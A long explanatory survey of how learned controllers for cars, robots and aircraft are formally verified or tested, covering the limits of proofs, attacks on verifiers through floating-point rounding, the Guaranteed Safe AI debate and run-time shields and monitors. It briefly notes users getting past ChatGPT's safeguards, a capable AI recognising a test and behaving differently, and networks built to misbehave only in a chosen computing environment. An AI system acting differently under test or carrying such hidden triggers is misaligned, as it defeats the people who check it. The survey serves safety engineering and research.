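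The highway score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ghalan and colleagues chose their criterion on that road. They fitted T there, having first tried judging each network by its worst single image, which rejected networks that drove well. A simpler rule, that a network is safe only in the conditions it trained on, gets 11 of the 12 cases right, one more than the proofs. Its only mistake is the clear-trained network in highway fog. The comparison favors this rule unfairly, because Ghalan and colleagues kept training each mixed-trained network until it could drive in all four conditions, but it still shows that 12 cases can establish little.

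Both disagreements involve the mixed-trained arterial network, one in fog and the other at night. In each case, the average error stays within the tolerance when the fog or darkness has the same strength at every position. It exceeds the tolerance only when the strength changes between positions so that every image shifts the steering in the same direction. Ghalan and colleagues found combinations of strengths that reach 1.18 and 1.21 times the tolerance, so loose bounds do not explain the disagreements. But no car will meet fog or darkness that changes in exactly this pattern every 14 metres.

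The failed proof for fog may still point to a real weakness. Sixteen more mixed networks trained for this road took a stricter driving test. None passed, and every one that got as far as fog failed there. The failed proof for night looks like a false alarm, because the car stayed closer to the lane centre at night than in clear conditions.

Low sun was the only one of the three disturbances that could be certified on this road, yet it brought the car to the edge of the lane. One possible reason is that the tolerance allows the full 2.19 feet for the disturbance alone, although this network already drifts by up to 1.30 feet in clear conditions.

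### Were there failures "between the test cases"?

The clear-trained arterial network's average error at full strength was 0.69 times the tolerance in fog and 0.37 times in low sun, so a test on only full-strength images would have passed it. The error was larger at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance in fog at s = 0.41 and 1.87 times in low sun at s = 0.60. The network left its lane on every lap in both conditions, and Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure occurred at strengths between those tested.

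The intermediate strengths cannot explain those laps, because the simulator rendered fog and low sun at full strength throughout and the network never received a blended image while driving. The car left its lane at s = 1, where the average error was within the tolerance. The criterion did not detect what caused this, and the network failed it for a different reason. The same seems to have happened with the clear-trained network in low sun on the highway, where the car left its lane although the error did not exceed the tolerance at any single strength.

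Averaging is a likely cause, because the tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, while the average covers about three and a half minutes of driving. If a network steers too far left by three times the tolerance for half of the lap and too far right by the same amount for the other half, the average error is zero, but the car soon leaves its lane. The images could also contribute, because they show the road from fixed positions, and a car that has started to drift gets views that the proof did not cover.

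None of the 12 cases shows a network that drives well in clear conditions and in full fog but leaves the lane in thinner fog, which would be a true failure between the test cases. Such failures may well exist, and Ghalan and colleagues, who call their evidence preliminary, plan to drive at the intermediate strengths. Even then, a blended image does not quite match thinner fog. For example, if fog lets through 50% of the light from 20 metres away and 25% from 40 metres, an equal blend with the clear image lets through 75% and 62.5%. Real fog that lets through 75% at 20 metres would let through about 56% at 40 metres.

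### A proof inside an estimate

CROWN's bounds on the steering are sound. But the step from those bounds to staying in the lane depends on a sample of positions, an average over the route and a fitted value of T, so the whole argument is semi-formal.

The value of T matters most in the close cases. Ghalan and colleagues report that every highway verdict would stay the same over a 1.7-fold range of T, but they don't claim this for the arterial road. The tolerance is proportional to 1/T², so reducing T by about a hundredth of a second would bring the error of 1.01 in fog within tolerance. With T = 1.5 seconds, roughly the human reaction time they cite for comparison, the tolerance would be 52% larger. The worst combinations they found for the mixed-trained network in fog and at night would then be acceptable, and both disagreements might disappear.

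### Choosing among 780 navigation policies

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues used proof to choose between controllers that looked equally good. This is the study that found 752 of 780 policies collision-prone, although each policy had succeeded in at least 96% of its training runs. Three rules against collisions forbade the robot to drive forward when an obstacle was within 18.5 centimetres, straight ahead or slightly to one side, and the robot had room to turn. Three more covered endless turning on the spot, such as 12 right turns of 30 degrees that return the robot to its original heading.

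All 260 policies trained with the DDQN algorithm broke at least one of the collision rules, compared with 236 of the 260 trained with PPO. The success rates did not reveal this difference, but they are consistent with it, because a 96% success rate allows a collision in one run out of 25 and the rules apply to any combination of sensor readings, however rare. Amir and colleagues confirmed on a physical robot that policies with violations misbehaved, but they do not report how often.

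They also ran a gradient attack, a quick search for counterexamples that verifiers often run first. It found 1,421 violations of the collision rules, compared with the verifier's 2,126. The attack started only once per rule, from the centre of the allowed inputs, so more starting points would probably have narrowed the gap.

To compare training algorithms fairly, Amir and colleagues counted a collision violation only if the score for driving forward exceeded the scores for the other actions by a large margin, which 75% of the decisions in a sample of ordinary runs did not reach. A policy could therefore pass and still drive into an obstacle when the margin was smaller. An engineer who wanted to deploy either of the two policies that passed would have to verify it again without the margin requirement.

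### Collisions under ideal conditions

Most proofs about ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, concern single advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead checked whether the aircraft avoid each other. They assumed conditions that favor the system, with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with each advisory, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed.

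Bak and Tran's method works backwards from a collision. For each group of states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, it computes where they must have been one second earlier and keeps only the states in which the network would have given the advisory that led there. It repeats this until no states remain or until the aircraft are far enough apart to be outside the system's range. In the second case, it has found a path to a collision. To make the search finite, Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network. They then replay any collision on the original system, which does no rounding, so rounding does not cause the collisions they report.

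They usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one collision, an aircraft flying at 114 feet per second is already clear of the path of an intruder approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The system issues right-turn advisories for almost a minute, steering the aircraft back into the intruder's path.

The networks had done well in earlier simulations. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, simulated 10 million encounters with sensor noise for a similar set of 45 networks. The probability of a near-collision was 0.01451%, compared with 0.01472% for the lookup table they replaced. The difference is about 21 near-collisions, too few to show that either is better.

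These results are compatible with Bak and Tran's. The simulations indicated only that the networks caused no more collisions than the table, not that collisions were impossible. They also showed that an earlier version of the networks had about 25% more near-collisions than the table, a fault that a search for single collisions would not measure. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen retrained that version. But when a simulated encounter with noisy sensors ends badly, it is hard to tell whether the sensors or the advisory caused it, whereas Bak and Tran's collisions occur with perfect sensors.

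Bak and Tran also ran their own simulations, with starting conditions spread evenly over the system's whole range. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, 1.5 million runs produced about 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference changed, the average fell to 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million runs. Nearly all the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a very fast intruder. In 150 million runs with a changing altitude difference, no aircraft guided by the system collided while flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

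They did prove safety under narrower conditions. For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, with an intruder at any speed in the system's range, the proof took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. For a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder, it took about a minute. Both proofs apply to the system with rounded inputs and check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the danger zone in half a second, so the checks could miss a collision at that speed.

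### A clean record and 11,059 counterexamples

The sharpest contrast between the two kinds of verdict comes from a network that controls a car's speed in a single lane. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) first proved which accelerations always leave the car able to stop in time, however hard the car in front brakes within its physical limits. They then searched for situations in which the network chooses an acceleration outside this set. If no such situation existed, the car could never hit the one in front, however long the trip.

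Prebet and colleagues trained their first network in a simulator where the car in front rarely brakes hard. When that car did brake hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. They trained a second network with frequent emergency stops, and it completed 1,000 such runs without a crash. The search then took 1.9 hours and returned 11,059 regions of unsafe decisions. They replayed one situation from each region with the front car braking, and 8,713 of the replays ended in a crash.

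Both results can be true. The 1,000 clean runs put the crash rate below about 0.3% for starting situations drawn in the same way, and the counterexamples may be rare among those situations. The number of counterexamples is a poor measure of risk. Replays for the first network produced only 3,593 crashes, fewer than for the second, but the first did far worse in ordinary tests with a braking car.

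In 40 of the replays, the car crashed even when it braked as the theorem requires. Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the simulator's coarse time steps, and finer steps eliminated them.

### Missed failures, false alarms and cost

No controller in these studies failed a test in a condition its certificate covered, but the studies include few certificates. The steering study has five nontrivial ones. If each had a one-in-three chance of being wrong, all five would still be correct about 13% of the time.

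Failed proofs were a less reliable sign of danger. Two of the seven in the steering study were for networks that drove well, and 21% of the replays for the second speed controller ended without a crash even though the front car braked hard. Replaying a counterexample in the full simulation takes little effort and shows whether it matters, as long as the simulator is accurate enough.

Finding a failure usually takes much less time than proving that there is none. Bak and Tran usually found a collision within a minute, while their proof for fast aircraft took half an hour and covered a much smaller range of speeds. For the navigation policies, checking a single decision took seconds, but 9.6% of all the checks timed out after 12 hours, each on a sequence of 12 decisions. Those checks used about 5,400 hours of computation without producing an answer. The steering proofs took a few minutes each,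 about as long as the test laps, because they relied on the fitted constant to account for the car's motion. Sampling can also estimate averages accurately. SFV's safe rates, for example, came within 1% of Neurify's. But this does not help with a collision that occurs once in 21 million runs.

Testing first and proving only what is left may take the least computation. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this for a car that uses camera images for emergency braking. The method divides the starting states into cells and simulates many random runs from each. If one run fails, it marks the whole cell unsafe. Random runs find most of the failures, so the computationally intensive reachability analysis has fewer cells to cover. On a benchmark with greyscale images, the method settled every state, whereas the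 best earlier verifier had left 38% undecided.

In their proofs, as in the steering study, a second network generates the camera images from the car's state and physical conditions such as lighting. The proof lets these conditions change at every step, but the lighting stayed constant within each training run. A cell may therefore fail the proof because of flickering light that no driver would meet. With colour images, Akinwande and colleagues settled just over 80% of the states, and the rest could be safe or unsafe.

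## What a formal proof leaves out

A formal proof shows that a stated property follows from a stated model. The property may be the wrong one, the model may not match the machine, or the verifier may contain a mistake. For many networks in use today, the proof is also far too large to attempt.

### Missing and empty properties

A verifier checks only the properties it is given. One of the networks in the ProVe experiments met all 15 properties that Corsi and colleagues checked and still chose wrong actions. Engineers usually make the list more complete with a hazard analysis, in which they work through what could go wrong before they write any of it. Farrell and colleagues describe one for a drone that inspects underground mines. The hazards include flying too close to a surface, causing an explosion and losing signal. Loss of signal led to a requirement that the drone retrace its path and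 land by itself, which collision rules alone would not have covered. Running the machine also helps, because a tester can recognise a crash that no property describes.

A property can also be true without constraining the network. Suppose a network receives the distance to an obstacle scaled to lie between 0 and 1, but an engineer writes a rule in metres, "if the distance is greater than 5, never brake hard". No input has a scaled distance above 5, so the verifier finds no counterexample and returns UNSAT almost immediately, as it would for any network. Logicians call such a property vacuous. The opposite mistake, a rule that begins "if the distance is less than 5", is easier to notice because the rule applies to every input and the proof will probably fail.

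The engineer can catch an empty "if" part by using the verifier to search for an input that satisfies it. The engineer can also run the proof on a deliberately bad controller. If that controller passes, the property is too weak. A property can be too weak even when nothing is wrong with its "if" part. For example, a robot that never moves will never hit a wall, so a safety property needs a second property that requires the robot to reach its target.

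Gaps in a list of requirements matter more when a controller is trained to satisfy it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may track real harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimises for it. A robot trained never to turn right near an obstacle on its right could learn to scrape past it in a straight line, which the rule allows.

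### "A pedestrian is ahead"

The rules for ACAS Xu refer to distances and angles, which are inputs to the network. A camera-based controller receives millions of pixel values, and nobody has a formula that separates the images with a pedestrian from those without one.

Many proofs avoid the problem by covering every image whose pixels differ only slightly from those of a given photograph. They don't cover a different pedestrian, or the same pedestrian a step further to the left. The steering study and the work on emergency braking instead generated images from a few known quantities, such as the strength of fog. Their proofs cover much larger changes, but only in images that the generator can produce.

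Dalrymple and colleagues favour stating the property for the whole vehicle. "The car never touches a pedestrian" is easy to write in terms of positions and speeds, unlike "this image contains a pedestrian". But the proof must then make an assumption about the detector, such as that it never misses a pedestrian within 40 metres for more than three frames in a row. At ten frames a second and 10 metres per second, the car travels 3 metres in three frames, so the engineer can add 3 metres to the braking distance. The proof is sound, but only tests on real images can support the assumption. Misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, and the detector may miss someone in dark clothing at night in every frame.

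Another option is to use a second neural network to define "pedestrian". The property becomes "whenever the second network detects a pedestrian, the controller brakes", which a verifier can check. The proof then shows only that the controller is consistent with the second network, and both may miss the same person.

### When the model of the machine is wrong

Closed-loop proofs rely on equations of motion, which may leave out a real machine's worn brakes, slow actuators and faulty sensors. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris, for which engineers had written 20 requirements. Some seemed to be met in simulation, but experiments on a physical testbed exposed hardware limits that the simulation had not shown.

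The braking car shows what such an error does to a proof. Its barrier function was B = v²/8 − d, where v is the speed and d is the distance to the obstacle, and its brakes slowed it by 5 m/s². Now let the road take away up to w of that, so that the car slows by only 5 − w. When B reaches zero and the car brakes, B changes at a rate of

−(5 − w)v/4 + v = (w − 1)v/4.

This is negative only if w is less than 1. On a wet road with w = 2, B rises and the proof fails. From 10 m/s, the car needs 16.7 metres to stop, but the old barrier allowed it to start braking only 12.5 metres from the obstacle. It would hit the obstacle at 5 m/s.

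To restore the proof, the engineer models w as a disturbance that can take any value from 0 to 2, and looks for a barrier that works for all of them. B = v²/5 − d works because its rate of change, (2w − 5)v/5, is at most −v/5. Brakes that respond up to 0.3 seconds late add 0.3v to the required distance, and a sensor that overstates the distance by up to 0.5 metres adds another 0.5 metres.

| What the proof allows for | Distance needed at 10 m/s | Top speed if the car sees 20 m ahead |
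|---|---|---|
| Original barrier | 12.5 m | 12.6 m/s |
| Up to 2 m/s² less braking | 20 m | 10 m/s |
| Also a delay of up to 0.3 s | 23 m | 9.3 m/s |
| Also a sensor error of up to 0.5 m | 23.5 m | 9.2 m/s |

The new proof requires the car to drive about 28% slower, even on dry roads, where the old proof was valid. Wider limits reduce performance further, and eventually no controller passes, as with Lavaei's spacecraft. Limits of this kind also do not cover a broken sensor, because a sensor that always reports a clear road can be wrong by any amount. The design therefore needs a second sensor or a way to detect the fault.

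According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and ten steps a second, this lower bound is 90% after 100 seconds and under 3% after an hour. The bound is pessimistic because many modelling errors do no harm. But the proof doesn't determine ε, so the engineer has to estimate it from data.

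### Correct proofs that fail on a computer

Most verifiers model networks using exact real arithmetic, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of digits. In single precision, the usual format for networks, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1.

That is enough to sabotage the toy controller with c = 1.5. Let t = (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴, and change the output to

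y = 1.5 − |x1 − x2| − 2(1 − t).

With real numbers, t is 1 and the last term disappears, so a verifier correctly proves that y is at least 0.5. In single precision, t is 0 and y is at most −0.5, so the controller is unsafe on every input despite the proof.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker could exploit rounding even without touching the network. They attacked image classifiers that MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had declared robust:

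1. Dim a photograph until MIPVerify only just certifies it, so that an extra dimming of less than one part in ten million would lose the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change to the image that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Make tiny random changes to that image until rounding errors tip the network over.

They repeated the attack on several CPU and GPU implementations of the same network, since each rounds differently. When they could also choose the network's weights, they made the verifier CROWN give a wrong result. A year later, Zombori and colleagues attacked the integer-programming solver inside a verifier by exploiting rounding in the solver's calculations.

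Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) found in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can handle its own rounding perfectly and still give a wrong result. They built networks that detect the computer's numerical precision or the order in which it adds numbers, and misbehave only in a chosen computing environment. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour. The order of addition is a particular problem because parallel hardware can change it from one run to the next.

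Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much this matters for networks that nobody has sabotaged. The certifier he tested, whose code comes with a formal proof, computes how quickly an image classifier's scores can change and certifies an image if the winning score has a large enough lead. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for image changes of about two millionths or less, and none for any test image at the standard sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3.

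He then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In real-number arithmetic, the two changes almost exactly cancel. The network's accuracy hardly changed (98.33% instead of 98.40%), and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. The same change to two other networks produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

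Rounding is mostly a security problem. An engineer who trained the network and proved its property with a comfortable margin faces little risk from it, but one who bought the network cannot rely on the margin alone. To address this, Murray calculates how far rounding can move the outputs and certifies an image only if the margin also covers that movement. His new certifier rejected every certificate that he had shown to be false, and it still takes only milliseconds per image. On most of the networks, it rejected few correct certificates. Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem by using quantised networks, which use whole numbers.

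### The 2026 tolerance rule

Rounding also made it hard to judge the annual verification contest. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample even if it broke the property's limits by a small tolerance. For the toy controller with c = 1, y is never negative on the square, so the property holds. But the point x1 = 1.0001, x2 = 0, just outside the square, gives y = −0.0001. If one tool proved the property and another submitted this point as a counterexample, the judges could count both answers as correct.

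In 2026 the organisers began requiring the submitted input to meet the original limits exactly. They then run the network on it themselves, using a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is accepted, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output is within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that submitted the input still earns full points, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the result in a borderline case can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

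### Checking the verifier

Verifiers are large programs, and they have bugs. One remedy is to have the verifier output its proof so that a much smaller program can check it. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the proof, so a bug in the search can waste time but cannot make the checker accept a false result.

The main obstacle is size, because a branch-and-bound proof has to justify every branch. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes these proofs as extremely large, and its method for shrinking them adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that verifiers also have to switch off some shortcuts when they write proofs. It recovers one of them by splitting the proof in two. One part shows that a smaller, simplified network has the property, and the other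 shows that this network's outputs include everything the original can produce.

Researchers can also prove parts of the verifier itself correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for the part of the verifier VERAPAK that divides up the input region, proving that it always finishes and divides the region correctly. The proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that judge each piece.

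A formal proof applies only to the version of the network given to the verifier, which may not be the version the machine runs. Engineers typically train a network in one program, export it to a standard file format and give that file to the verifier, while the machine may run a third version. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists ways these versions can differ, such as in how they prepare the input data or pad the edges of an image. TorchLean defines the network once in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and uses that definition both to run the network and to verify it. The proof does not cover the code that runs on graphics cards.

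### The gap in size

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. Going by their layer sizes, none of the networks that tools proved safe in the 2026 closed-loop competition has many more than 10,000. OpenVLA, a 2024 open model for controlling robot arms, has about 7 billion, and Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 driving model has about 10 billion. Both are more than 500,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network. They also take in camera images, which makes safety properties harder to state and to prove.

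Verifiers have proved properties of networks much larger than those in ACAS Xu, including an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and Murray notes that researchers have applied his type of certificate to models with billions of parameters. Those results cover only small changes to one input at a time, while a closed-loop proof must cover a whole region of states.

One remedy is to train a small network to imitate the large one, which is called distillation, and then verify the small one. The ACAS Xu networks were made in a similar way, by imitating a lookup table. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest extracting the method a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code, which programmers already know how to verify.

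The proof covers only the copy, so the copy has to control the machine. An engineer could extend the proof to the original network if the copy's steering were always within 2 degrees of the original's, by treating the difference as a disturbance. But proving that limit for every input means verifying the large network, which distillation was meant to avoid. Comparing the two on a sample gives a semi-formal result. A small copy is also unlikely to interpret a street scene as well as a model with billions of parameters. In practice, engineers may be able to distil the part that chooses actions and still have no proof about the part that interprets images.

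### Proof-based safety for AI in general

Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to extend this approach from robots to all kinds of powerful AI systems. A system they call "guaranteed safe" has three parts. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model. In the cruise-control benchmark, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is the minimum gap, and the verifier is a tool such as CORA.

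The proposal's case for proof rests on the weakness of testing. Developers tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An adversary may always be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave differently in it. However, the proposal doesn't require absolute proof. A proved limit on the probability of failure is enough, and an estimate that converges as computing time increases is enough where no proof is available, so some semi-formal methods might qualify.

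Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a precise enough model of the things that make advanced AI dangerous. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine can never make a harmful virus, for example, would require predicting what an unknown virus does to a human body. He adds that the measurements needed to start such a calculation do not exist, and that a buyer could not easily confirm that the machine they received matches the one described in the proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing what the proposal needs to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

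Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be sound without being precise. For example, it is enough to know that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting its exact value. For viruses, she proposes comparing each viral protein with the proteins on the surface of a human cell to check whether any could help the virus enter. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, and she acknowledges that nobody can do it yet.

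This is the same method used for the disturbance in the braking example, and it has the same drawback. A sound model always exists, since a model in which anything can happen is sound, but nothing useful can be proved from it. The dispute is over whether anyone can build a model of a cell or a society that is both sound and narrow enough to be useful. The evidence from learned controllers shows that proofs are feasible for cars with six state variables, but it does not extend to anything as complex as a cell.

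Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests a way to keep biology out of the proof. A safety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine never makes anything else. That is a property of software and hardware, so proving it is much more realistic. The board would still have to judge which sequences are harmless, and if it permitted a harmful one by mistake, the machine could make it despite the proof.

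Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, chaotic systems or problems that depend on what one particular person does. She expects it to work for power grids, supply chains and critical software. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood areas like these to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the most dangerous AI systems to argue that it is necessary. He also thinks it inconsistent to plan for run-time monitoring if one really has a guarantee. His complaint about scope is fair, but the one about monitoring is weaker. A proof applies only while the model matches the machine, and a monitor can detect when it stops matching. In the debris-catching study, monitors detected faults the engineers had introduced on purpose.

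### What AI-written proofs could change

AI already helps with the proofs themselves, though Dickson also doubts that it will help soon enough. Murray developed the theory behind his certifier with Claude Code and ChatGPT, which also helped write the formal proofs for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Rocq checked every step, so he did not have to trust their reasoning, but he still had to read the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements to make sure they matched what he meant. AI also helped write the Python program that issues the certificates, but that program has no formal proof.

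Making proofs easier to produce should help most with the verifier. Proofs about rounding, like Murray's, and about a verifier's code, like those for VERAPAK, are tedious for people but easy for a computer to check. AI could also search for barrier functions and other certificates, which a verifier would still check. AI cannot remove the worst-case limits on verifying large networks, but it may find better ways to handle the cases engineers care about.

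It could also help with specifications, for example by producing odd situations that a rule permits, but a person would have to decide whether those situations are acceptable. Physical assumptions need measurements. The braking proof assumes that a wet road never reduces deceleration by more than 2 m/s², and only tests on wet roads can support that number.

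## When a semi-formal assessment is enough to justify deployment

Few learned controllers have a proof of safety, so whoever approves one usually has to decide whether sampled evidence is enough. That depends on how bad a failure would be, how rare it has to be, who can influence the inputs, and what other safeguards could keep a bad decision by the controller from causing an accident.

### Arguments for accepting less than proof

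Sampling works best when the assessment only has to rank candidates. A thousand random inputs per controller are plenty to tell a violation rate of 5% from one of 10%. Telling 0.10% from 0.12% requires about 900,000, but running them takes only about half a second for small networks. The estimates can be biased, as long as the bias affects all the candidates about equally. But a ranking doesn't show that the top candidate is good enough. Only two of the 780 navigation policies in the 2022 study passed every check, and without those two, the top-ranked policy would have been one that failed at least one check.

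A controller also needs less evidence of safety if its failures would do little harm. A 10-kilogram robot moving at 0.2 metres per second carries 0.2 joules of kinetic energy and can bump into a shin without injuring anyone. A 500-kilogram vehicle at 2 metres per second carries 1,000 joules. If the small robot's motor cannot drive it any faster, the limit on collision energy holds whatever the network does. If only software caps the speed, a software error can remove the limit. Small failures also add up: 1,000 robots that each make 20 trips a day and fail on 0.1% of them produce 20 failures a day. Even a slow robot can do harm without hitting anyone, for example by stopping in front of a fire exit.

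If the acceptable failure rate is high enough, testing can justify deployment. Ten robots that run around the clock for 12.5 days without a failure support a claim, with 95% confidence, of less than one failure per 1,000 hours. To support a claim of less than one failure per million hours, the same robots would have to run without a failure for about 34 years. Checking properties on sampled cases can supplement such a test by covering dangerous situations that rarely came up in it.

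Test results and weighted violation rates apply to future use only if it resembles the data. In the warehouse, 0.1% of the delivery robot's decisions were unsafe, but in a hospital 5.3% were. The case for deployment is stronger if engineers enforce the operating conditions instead of only observing them, for example by fencing off the work area or making the robot stop when the lights go out.

Sampled evidence is weakest when someone is looking for failures. Suppose a controller fails on one millionth of its inputs. A test with 100,000 random inputs will miss the failing region about 90% of the time, but an attacker who has the network's weights can use gradients to search for it directly. People can also look for failures without malice. Bored teenagers may discover that stepping towards a robot in a certain way makes it reverse into a shelf, and will then do it repeatedly.

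A hard physical limit on harm can justify deployment by itself. A testable failure rate is enough only if conditions are stable and nobody is attacking, because the measured rate doesn't apply otherwise. Ranking is never enough. The argument that a separate safeguard will catch the controller's mistakes applies most widely, because it can work even when the possible harm is severe and the controller is mediocre.

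### The case for insisting on proof

When a failure could kill hundreds of people, neither sampled inputs nor test runs can show that the failure rate is as low as regulators expect. The problem is worse when many aircraft use the same network, because every copy makes the same mistakes, whereas pilots make different ones. A storm that puts 50 aircraft into conditions where the network fails could cause 50 failures in an afternoon. Where an adversary can choose the inputs, only a proof holds for every choice within the stated set.

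There are two good arguments against requiring a formal proof before deployment. First, a proof covers only a stated set of inputs, which for camera images is usually small, and an attacker can choose inputs outside it. Second, refusing to deploy does harm if the existing system is worse. Nobody has proved Waymo's cars safe, yet they have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. A rule that required proof would have left their trips to human drivers. This second argument is weaker in aviation, where the existing systems are already extremely safe.

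Engineers can avoid much of this dispute by proving something smaller than the controller.

### Run-time safeguards

Searching ProVe's list of unsafe boxes before each action is a simple safeguard, proposed by Corsi and colleagues. Their robot arm takes about 0.01 seconds to turn a joint by 2 degrees. At the arm's low violation rates, searching the whole list took less time than that, so the check would not slow the arm down. At a violation rate of about 12%, a search took about 1.02 seconds, roughly a hundred times as long as the movement. The safeguard provides a guarantee only if the list also includes any boxes that ProVe left undecided.

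The delay is avoidable because ProVe creates its boxes by repeated halving, so a program can find the right box with one comparison per cut instead of going through the whole list. For a rule about a single decision, the safeguard doesn't need a list. For example, a few lines of code can block the action if a joint is at its left limit and the network outputs "left". A list of unsafe regions is more useful when the check is slow, because the machine then has to run it only inside those regions. Corsi, Amir and colleagues built their 2024 method, verification-guided shielding, on this idea.

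A shield blocks any action that might leave the machine with no safe way to continue. At 10 metres per second, the braking car with the barrier B = v²/8 − d must stay at least 12.5 metres from an obstacle. If the shield checks every 0.1 seconds and the network chooses to coast when the car is 13.4 metres away, the car would be 12.4 metres away at the next check. That is too close, so the shield brakes instead. The proof concerns only the barrier, the brakes and the sensor, so it holds however large or badly trained the network is.

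The shield needs a model of the machine and a safe alternative to the blocked action. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* that earlier shielding methods assume a known model. A 2025 method that refines its limits during use still needs a verified fallback policy and a model written by an expert.

A fallback controller is a simple, well-tested program that takes over when the learned one can't handle a situation. The mine-inspection drone's routine for retracing its path and landing is an example. The switch has to happen while the fallback can still bring the system to safety, because a landing routine can't help a drone that is already a few centimetres from the rock.

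### Monitoring a certificate that may be wrong

A safeguard that relies on a learned barrier certificate can fail if the machine's behaviour has changed since training, perhaps because the floor has become slippery. In October 2026 Cao and colleagues published a method for noticing this during use. Like the earlier certificates for random motion, their function B must never rise on average. Because B is at least 1 at every unsafe state, the machine stays safe with probability at least 1 minus the starting value of B. The monitor tests whether B really never rises on average by placing bets that it does:

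1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Choose a stake λ based on how B has changed so far. The stake is zero if B has mostly been falling lately and larger if it has been rising.
3. Observe the next change in B, called δ, and multiply the score by 1 + λδ.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 1/α. Otherwise, return to step 2.

If the certificate is valid, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so a gambler who starts with one coin has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins, whatever the betting strategy. An alarm set at 20 coins (α = 5%) therefore goes off in at most 5% of runs when the certificate is valid. The method needs no model of the machine.

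This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. Suppose B starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 at every step. After nine steps B reaches 1 and the machine may already be unsafe, but the score is only 5. The score is this low because the monitor bets nothing at first, when it has no data, and must keep later bets small enough that the score can never become negative.

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on π0.5, a large pre-trained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They introduced a fault into 180 simulated runs, for example by rotating the arm's commands by 180 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. When an alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints, the number of unsafe runs fell from 83 to 19, or from 46% to 11%. Each check took 0.43 milliseconds. Many of the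 exits the monitor missed happened within 35 to 39 steps, before the score could build up.

In this test, the alarm threshold was lower early in each run, which raised the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. None of the runs without a fault triggered an alarm. With the standard threshold, 22% of the faulty runs were unsafe. Stopping the arm did not help it complete its task, which it did in 12 of the 180 faulty runs without the stop and in 10 with it.

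An alarm means that the certificate no longer applies to the machine, but the machine may still be safe. On another simulated system, added noise made the certificate invalid and 47% of runs triggered an alarm, but none of those runs became unsafe.

### How much a second layer adds

Suppose a controller fails once in 1,000 hours and its safeguard misses one failure in 1,000. If the controller's failures and the safeguard's misses are independent, the accident rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour. Now suppose that a tenth of the controller's failures have a cause that also defeats the safeguard, such as dirt on a shared camera. The rate becomes 10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001), or about 10⁻⁴ per hour, a hundred times higher.

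| Share of controller failures that also defeat the safeguard | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|
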